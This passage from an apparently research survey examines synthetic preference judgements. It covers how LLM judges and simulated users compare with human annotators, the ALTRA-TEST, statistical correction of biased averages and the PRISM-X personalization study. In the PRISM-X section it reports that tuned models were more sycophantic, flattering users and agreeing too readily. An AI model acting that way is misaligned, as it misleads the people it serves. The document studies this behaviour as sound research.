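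A model's judgements can also be more varied than human ones, although the main concern so far has been that they are too uniform. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used 78 tasks from real design studies, in which 2,073 people had chosen between versions of a screen, a layout or an illustration. GPT-4.1 saw the same images and simulated the participants. Its choices were more evenly spread than theirs, with an average entropy of 0.93 against 0.86, where 1 is an even split. For a choice between two designs, these values correspond to votes of 65–35 and 72–28.

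The design the model chose most often matched the participants' most common choice in only 53% of tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 matched it in 65%, but its distributions still differed significantly from the human ones in 38% of tasks, compared with 44% for GPT-4.1. In a few tasks, people were evenly divided but the model's votes were unanimous. Average entropy can therefore look only slightly too high even when the model's votes are too spread out in some tasks and too concentrated in others.

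The way Kuric and colleagues prompted the model probably explains much of the extra spread. They described a whole audience and had the model write 20 participants' responses at a time, so it could vary each choice based on the earlier ones. A judge model that receives the same question in separate sessions cannot do this.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives a more encouraging result. It compared 13 models with human coders on texts from 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed with one another more on texts where the human coders also disagreed. The paper measured the models' disagreement using Gini impurity, the chance that two verdicts drawn at random differ. In the studies with more reliable coding, this was 0.075 on texts where the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the studies with less reliable coding, the figures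 were 0.085 and 0.239.

The models therefore disagreed most where people did, but they disagreed less than people. An impurity of 0.250 corresponds roughly to an 11–2 vote among 13 models, while a 2–1 split among three coders has an impurity of 0.444.

| Study | Where the synthetic spread came from | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One model's probabilities | Chatbot answers | Little or no relation to human spread |
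| Inoshita and colleagues | Repeated answers from one model | Emotions in comments | Weak relation to human spread |
| Kuric and colleagues | One model simulating an audience | Designs | Too much spread on average, and often the wrong favourite |
| *Observational Equivalence* | Thirteen different models | Political texts | More spread where people split, but less than among people |

The type of disagreement also differs between these studies. Coders who apply a rulebook mostly disagree because a text or a rule is ambiguous, which can affect a model too. When the political scientists rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders. Clearer instructions cannot settle differences in taste, such as whether a reply to a friend should be gentle. Disagreement among models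 is therefore a reasonable way to find unclear prompts and borderline facts, but there is much less evidence that it finds differences in taste.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Since results vary so much between tasks, a developer needs a way to check a particular model on a particular dataset. The alternative annotator test, from 2025, leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that annotator did, within a chosen margin. The test requires all the annotators to label the same items, which is rare in preference datasets.

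Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels per item but no record of who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among these labels, using Krippendorff's alpha. Call it $R_h$.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label and calculate the agreement again. Call it $R_m$.
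4. Repeat many times. The model passes if the following quantity is positive in at least 95% of the repetitions:

$$R_m-R_h+0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

The last term lets the model increase disagreement by up to a tenth. In MultiPref, where human agreement was 0.28, that is an increase of up to 0.072.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 47%. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasiveness. About 100 items were usually enough to reach a decision. One dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and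 eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

However, a model can pass this test without capturing diverse preferences. Suppose users split 80–20 on every pair, and a model always picks the majority's answer. Two random users agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, which gives an alpha of 0.36 if the answers appear in random order. The model agrees with a random user on 80% of pairs. Replacing one of three users with the model therefore raises average agreement to 76% and alpha to 0.52. The model passes easily, although it never gives the answer that a fifth of users want.

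Omar and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. In the real datasets, replacing a human label with a model's raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. They treat higher agreement as a sign that the model is a better annotator than another recruit would be. That is reasonable when the aim is one good label per item, but for estimating p*, higher agreement means that the labels have become more uniform than the users.

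They propose two stricter versions of the test for datasets meant to capture different perspectives. The first is run separately within each group of annotators. It needs at least three labels per item from every group, which most datasets lack. MultiPref, for instance, has only four annotators per pair in total. The second version also fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin. In the 80–20 example, the highest alpha it would allow is 0.36 + 0.064, or about 0.42, so the majority-following model would fail.

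Even the stricter versions use a single synthetic label for each item, so they can show whether a model's label fits in among human labels but not whether ten synthetic judgements would reproduce a 7–3 vote. The test also becomes less informative as human agreement falls, because the allowance grows with disagreement. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold.

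### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A developer can also accept that synthetic judgements are biased and measure the bias. Liu and colleagues describe training on synthetic labels as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with a proxy, so the main statistical questions are how far the proxy is from the human value and how its bias affects later training. If the developer needs only an average, a random sample of human labels is enough to remove the bias, an approach statisticians call prediction-powered inference.

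Suppose a developer has profiles of 10,000 users and wants to know how many would prefer a short answer to a long one. A language model predicts each user's choice, and 70% of the synthetic judgements favour the short answer. The developer then asks 500 of the users, chosen at random. In this sample, 68% of the synthetic judgements favour the short answer, but only 58% of the users do. The model has overestimated support by 10 percentage points in the sample, so the developer subtracts 10 points from the overall figure:

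$$70\%+(58\%-68\%)=60\%$$

In general, with $s_i$ for the synthetic judgement of user i and $h_i$ for that user's real choice, both coded as 1 or 0, the estimate from N users with n of them checked is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}(h_i-s_i)$$

Because the users are chosen at random, the average error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error among all 10,000 users, however bad the model is. If the developer checks some users at a higher rate than others, they need to weight each checked error by one divided by that user's chance of selection. *Observational Equivalence* uses the same correction when it estimates, from a random subset that researchers have checked, how many texts in a large collection are ambiguous.

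The simplest alternative is to ignore the model and report the 58% from the human sample. The corrected figure is 2 points higher because the synthetic judgements suggest that the 500 users were slightly less keen on short answers than the rest. With these numbers, that adjustment improves precision only if the model matches the real choices of at least about 75% of the users. At 80%, the synthetic judgements add about as much precision as 140 more human answers. At 65%, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human sample alone. The developer can guard against this by applying only part of the 2-point adjustment, and a smaller part the worse the model's predictions are.

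The correction does not fix individual labels. The sample shows that the synthetic judgements favour the short answer too often, but not which of the 9,500 unchecked judgements are wrong. The corrected values are also meaningless for a single person. Each checked user represents 20 users, so if the model predicted "short" (1) and the user chose "long" (0), that user's corrected value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. Values like this cancel out in the average, but they cannot be used as training labels.

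The same limit applies to soft labels in a preference dataset. Suppose synthetic vote shares are 10 points too high on average across 100,000 pairs. Subtracting 10 points from every label would correct the average, but a pair with a true share of 0.9 and a synthetic share of 0.7 would end up at 0.6, further from the truth. Estimating each pair's p* in this way would require a separate human sample for that pair, which is the expense developers wanted to avoid.

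Recalibration goes slightly further by making the correction depend on the model's prediction. If people support an answer 70% of the time when the model predicts 90%, the developer changes those predictions to 70%. Inoshita and colleagues tried three such methods on emotion labels. The best one reduced the distance from the human distributions by 12–14% for three of the four models but increased it slightly for the fourth. All four remained much further from those distributions than the classifier trained on human labels. Recalibration also cannot distinguish a pair people disagree on from one they agree on if the model predicts 90% for both. Liu and colleagues point to newer work that gives conditions under which training on many biased synthetic labels and a few human ones can recover human preferences.

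A correction that is accurate overall can also be wrong for a particular group. Suppose that the model overestimates support for short answers by 5 points among four-fifths of users and by 30 points among the remaining fifth. The average error is still 10 points, so the corrected overall estimate of 60% is right. But if the model predicts 70% support in the smaller group, where the true figure is 40%, subtracting 10 points gives 60%, which is still 20 points too high. That group needs a separate correction based on its own members.

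A random sample of 500 users would include about 100 people from that group, enough for a rough correction. It would include only about ten from a group making up 2% of users, and an estimate of support based on ten people has a margin of error of about 30 points. If the sample leaves a group out, for example because the survey was only in English, the human data contain no information about the model's error for that group. The developer then has to assume that the error is the same as for everyone else, and Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest that it often is not.

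## Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

A human sample can correct a synthetic average without showing which individual predictions are wrong. Checking those predictions requires real people whose earlier preferences are on record and who are willing to judge answers again. PRISM's identifiers and profiles made this possible. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 participants, born in 52 countries, to compare four models blind in September 2025, about two years after the original collection. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant.

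### Four models and the people they were tuned for

The generic model was the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompted model was either the same Llama or its 70-billion-parameter version, with a description of the participant in its instructions. Some descriptions contained only demographics, and others added GPT-4o's summary of the person's stated preferences and PRISM conversations. Kirk and colleagues made the third model by tuning the 8-billion-parameter version with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences.

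The fourth model also learned from everyone's data, but it had a separate embedding $e_u$ for each participant u, which the language model receives before the prompt. Each embedding is a weighted mixture of K components that all users share:

$$e_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}V_k$$

A person's few ratings therefore only have to determine K weights. With $\ell(e)$ for the DPO loss when the model receives embedding e, training minimises

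$$\text{loss}=\alpha\,\ell(e_u)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(e_0)$$

where $e_0$ is a generic embedding for people the model has no data about, and α sets the balance between the two.

Each participant completed four trials: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. They wrote an opening prompt, saw an answer from each model and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the conversations, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

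| Model | First choice after the opening answers | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | Weekly price, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Pooled tuning improved ratings about three-quarters as much as individual tuning did. The remaining difference of 1.5 points was statistically significant. The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in final rankings was far from significant.

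### Length and flattery

Some of the advantage of both tuned models came from longer answers. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being a participant's first choice. At that rate, length alone would give the tuned models 1.25 times the generic model's odds. The actual figures were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. Length alone would give the prompted model 0.82 times the generic model's odds, close to the actual 0.80, so its poor result may be due more to short answers than to profiles.

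After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the individually tuned model still had a significant advantage over the generic one on every main measure, and its advantage shrank less than that of the model with pooled tuning. This is some evidence that the individual embeddings captured more than a general liking for long answers. However, the adjustment assumes that length matters equally to everyone, when some people want detail and others find it tiresome.

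The tuned models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily or flattered the user. GPT-5.4 scored them half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations even after adjustment for length and other traits. On these figures, sycophancy accounts for about 1 point of the nearly 7-point gap in ratings between the two tuned models and the other two, and specific, tailored content accounts for about 2. Participants also gave higher ratings to models that acted like a friend, which the tuned models did more often. A two-minute conversation cannot show whether people are better off with such a model after months of use.

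*From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests that preference data need not be the only source of the sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. In PRISM-X, by contrast, the prompted model had the lowest sycophancy scores. The two studies used different models and prompts, and one used questions designed to elicit agreement, so the effect of a profile probably depends on the setting.

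### How much individual detail a dataset needs

For a developer with a dataset like PRISM, these results favour collecting preferences from a broad population before collecting a lot about each person, and collecting judgements of answers over background information. Models prompted with demographics averaged a rating of 52, and those prompted with the fuller summaries averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. The individually tuned model scored 65. It used ten embedding tokens (tokens are the units in which a model processes text) in place of a written description, which took 175 tokens for demographics or 581 for a summary. Participants also found methods that learn from explicit judgements and stated preferences more acceptable, with an average score of 74, than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits, which averaged 53.

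The small gain from individual tuning does not show that people want nearly the same things. PRISM contains a median of only 19 comparisons per person, which is very little data for learning someone's tastes. A model trained on pooled data can also adapt to individuals indirectly, because people who ask different questions often want different kinds of answer. If the participants returned with the same interests as before, the pooled model may already have served many of them well.

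It is also unclear how much of the gain came from personal data, because the two tuned models differed in training method as well. A fifth model that used another participant's embedding would have separated these effects. If people liked it as much as the model with their own embedding, the embeddings would not be capturing anything specific to them. Such tests are another reason to keep annotator identifiers, even when personal tuning is expected to help only a little.

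### GPT-4o in the role of each participant

To simulate each participant, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, description of their values and written instructions for an ideal AI model. They tested two conditions. In the easier one, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and tried to rank the models as that person would. In the other, it received the same general topic as the participant, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them. Developers who want to avoid recruiting people need the second kind of simulation, since the first still depends on human conversations.

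To compare two rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. With C for the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D for the number they put in opposite orders,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and random ones average 0. If a participant ranks the models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the simulation ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the two rankings order five of the six pairs of models the same way, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

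To get a human baseline, the researchers converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave in the same trial.

| | GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own conversations | The person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the models' overall popularity | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Average tau with the person's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
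| Same favourite as the person (chance is 25%) | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.22 means that the simulation put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant did, and 0.11 means about 56%. The participants' own ratings matched on about 79% of pairs.

The human baseline is generous because participants rated and ranked the same conversations minutes apart. It does not show whether they would give the same ranking a month later. It is an especially demanding standard for the second condition, in which GPT-4o judged conversations the participant never saw. Participants might also change their rankings if they talked to the four models again. Outdated profiles are a less likely explanation for the low scores, since 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

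### Why the average was right and the individuals were wrong

A simulation can match the average preference exactly without predicting who holds which preference, as with the simulated votes on the cancelled dinner. In the final rankings, the odds that a participant put the individually tuned model first were about 1.7 times the odds for the generic one. If the same odds apply when only those two are compared, the tuned model wins 63% of the time. A simulation that chose the tuned model in a random 63% of trials would match that share exactly but agree with the participant in only 53% of trials.

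The correlation of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks because it is based on only four data points, one for each model. The first simulation had a higher correlation, 0.99, but reversed the order of the two tuned models. The comparison between those two models matters most to someone testing a personalisation method.

A useful benchmark is a fixed guess that everyone shares the population's ranking, which puts individual tuning first, followed by pooled tuning, the generic model and the prompted one. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that this guess would name the right favourite in about a third of trials and have an average tau of about 0.22. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it was no better at naming favourites than the fixed guess, and its tau was half as high. When it read the real conversations, it matched the fixed guess on tau and beat it on favourites,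 40% to 33%, so it picked up some information about particular trials. This comparison suggests that much of the simulation's accuracy came from preferences that most people share. The simulation could still be useful, because a developer would not know the population's ranking in advance.

People and GPT-4o favoured long, specific and sycophantic answers to a similar degree. This similarity would help a simulation reproduce the overall ranking without any information about individuals.

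GPT-4o also had a strong position bias, while people's was mild. The order of the models was random, so each position should have received 25% of first places:

| Share of first places | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o reading real conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Random ordering spreads position bias evenly across the models, so the bias largely cancels out in the average, but an individual ranking is still wrong whenever a model wins because of its position. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order, but a developer who needs individual predictions should also run the simulator on the same conversations in several orders and combine the results.

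### Conversations that people would not have had

Simulated participants chose blander topics than real ones. They often raised general policy questions, such as remote work or universal basic income, while only real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated conversations were also much more alike than the real ones, particularly on emotional wellbeing. Prompts generated this way would leave out many contentious subjects, as Community Alignment's shared prompts do.

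Giving GPT-4o the participant's actual opening prompt did not improve its rankings. Tau stayed at about 0.1, so choosing the wrong topic was not the main reason for the poor predictions.

The style of conversation also differed. GPT-5.4 rated human messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and simulated ones 2.3. Simulated users flattered the assistant more, disclosed more about themselves and often repeated phrases from their profiles. The instruction to base messages on the profile may have encouraged GPT-4o to repeat these phrases. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found similar problems elsewhere, with simulated users writing longer messages, disclosing more and giving chatbots more positive feedback than real users did.

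These habits changed how the four models behaved. In human conversations, a more sycophantic message from one party tended to precede a more sycophantic one from the other. With simulated users, the models became less sycophantic after the user flattered them, but their answers were still more sycophantic overall, as well as more specific and more opinionated. A simulated evaluation can therefore misjudge a model even with a perfect judge, because it scores different answers from the ones people would receive.

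### Trained simulators and newer models

Kirk and colleagues note that their method, giving GPT-4o a written persona, is common but simple, and that more advanced simulators might do better. Several newer projects instead train a model on real users' messages.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator, *HumanLM*, to predict the beliefs, emotions and stance behind a person's reply before writing it. They asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and compare their own words with three simulated replies. 41.4% of participants found HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, against 30.6% and 27.9% for two other versions of the same base model. Training a model simply to imitate people's text worked badly in automated tests. The model's replies matched people's tone but often expressed the opposite opinion.

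In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation based on the same profile and tried to pick the human one. They were right 49.5% of the time for the trained simulator, no better than guessing, and more than 98% of the time for general-purpose models. Passing such a test shows that the text resembles something a person might write, but not that the simulator would prefer the same answers as the person in the profile.

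Other tests still find a large gap in naturalness. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real conversations led the best simulator, UserLM-2.0, by 28.2% on naturalness. But training a small simulator can make conversations far cheaper. UserLM-2.0 cost $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, while GPT-5.6-Sol cost $205.20. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested recent general models with and without retrieval, which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Retrieval made simulated dialogues closer in meaning to real ones for 11 of 12 models, but it improved each measure of how users signal approval or dissatisfaction for only 3 of 10.

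Better descriptions of users may also improve simulations. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, had a simulator re-enact real conversations from a written description of the user, then revised the description wherever the simulated behaviour differed. One round of revision raised the average fidelity score from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.1. A small model trained on these revisions wrote more effective descriptions than GPT-5.5. In the main test, the simulator re-enacts the same conversation the description came from, which is easier than predicting a new choice, but the descriptions also helped on unseen tasks.

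Evidence on individual choices is less encouraging. Across all the settings that He and colleagues tested, adding an annotator's own earlier judgements raised average accuracy only from 45.2% to 48.0% for harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Studies of "digital twins", which simulate one person from a large record of their answers, report higher figures. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins based on interviews and surveys that reproduced people's answers 86% as often as people reproduced their own. But in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with detailed personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, only slightly above the 0.746 for twins with only demographics, and random answers had 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that many predictions of personality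 scores had low average errors because they stayed close to the population average. A simulator needs to be more accurate than that average before a developer can claim that it represents an individual.

Newer model judges have similar trouble with personalised answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people and models compare personalised answers with generic ones. People judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones. Every model judge gave higher scores than the people did, and the best judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with human ratings at no more than about 0.37. The human raters correlated with one another at only 0.33, so the judges' inflated scores are stronger evidence against them than their low correlation. The human raters were also judging on behalf of other users. *Language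 Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) avoids that problem by asking the users themselves about personalised research reports. Four model judges predicted these users' satisfaction no better than always giving the most common verdict would.

In these studies, simulators that imitated users' writing better did not reliably predict their judgements better. None of the studies repeats the PRISM-X comparison with a trained simulator or a newer model, so they do not show how high tau could now be.

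### Testing a method on the users it assumes

Researchers often test methods for diverse users on simulated users, and the results can be circular. Suppose a simulator makes everyone under 30 prefer blunt replies and everyone else prefer gentle ones, with half the users in each group. A method that chooses the style by age will please every simulated user, while a model that is always blunt will please half of them. But if 70% of real people in both age groups prefer bluntness, the age-based method pleases only 50% of them and the blunt model pleases 70%. The simulated test favours the wrong method because the simulator and the method are built on the same mistaken assumption about age.

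Simulated users are still useful for checking an algorithm when the true preferences must be known. Aouad and colleagues, for example, needed a panel of simulated personas to measure how closely their sign estimator recovered the average taste. Such a test shows that a method works if people resemble the simulation, but a separate study of people is needed to establish whether they do.

Using one model to both generate and judge answers adds another source of circularity. Among the five models in *Re-Centering Humans*, those that mentioned a user's traits more often in their own answers also gave more credit for such mentions when judging (a correlation of 0.90). Human raters showed almost no preference for these mentions. A developer who uses the same model for both roles could therefore reward remarks like "given your interest in cooking" without making the answers more useful.

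Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the user simulator used for training, then had 283 people compare them. Training with a model playing a user raised the assistant's scores with that simulator, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages 58% of the time. On an automated benchmark, adding personas to the role-playing simulator narrowed the gap but did not close it, and using a larger model to play the user brought no clear gain.

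The experiment measured overall quality, not how well the assistant served people with different tastes. It is still good evidence that an assistant that does well with simulated users may not do well with real ones, and that data from real users can reduce this problem.

Suh and colleagues also found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when paired with a different simulator, so testing against several can expose a method that has adapted to the quirks of one. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence that a result is right. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six simulators with survey answers from 12 countries. Disagreement among the simulators was a good guide to which estimated differences between countries were unreliable (AUROC 0.87), but a weaker guide for single-country estimates (0.71). An error that all six simulators share doesn't produce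 disagreement. If it affects two countries equally, it cancels when they are compared but remains in each country's own estimate.
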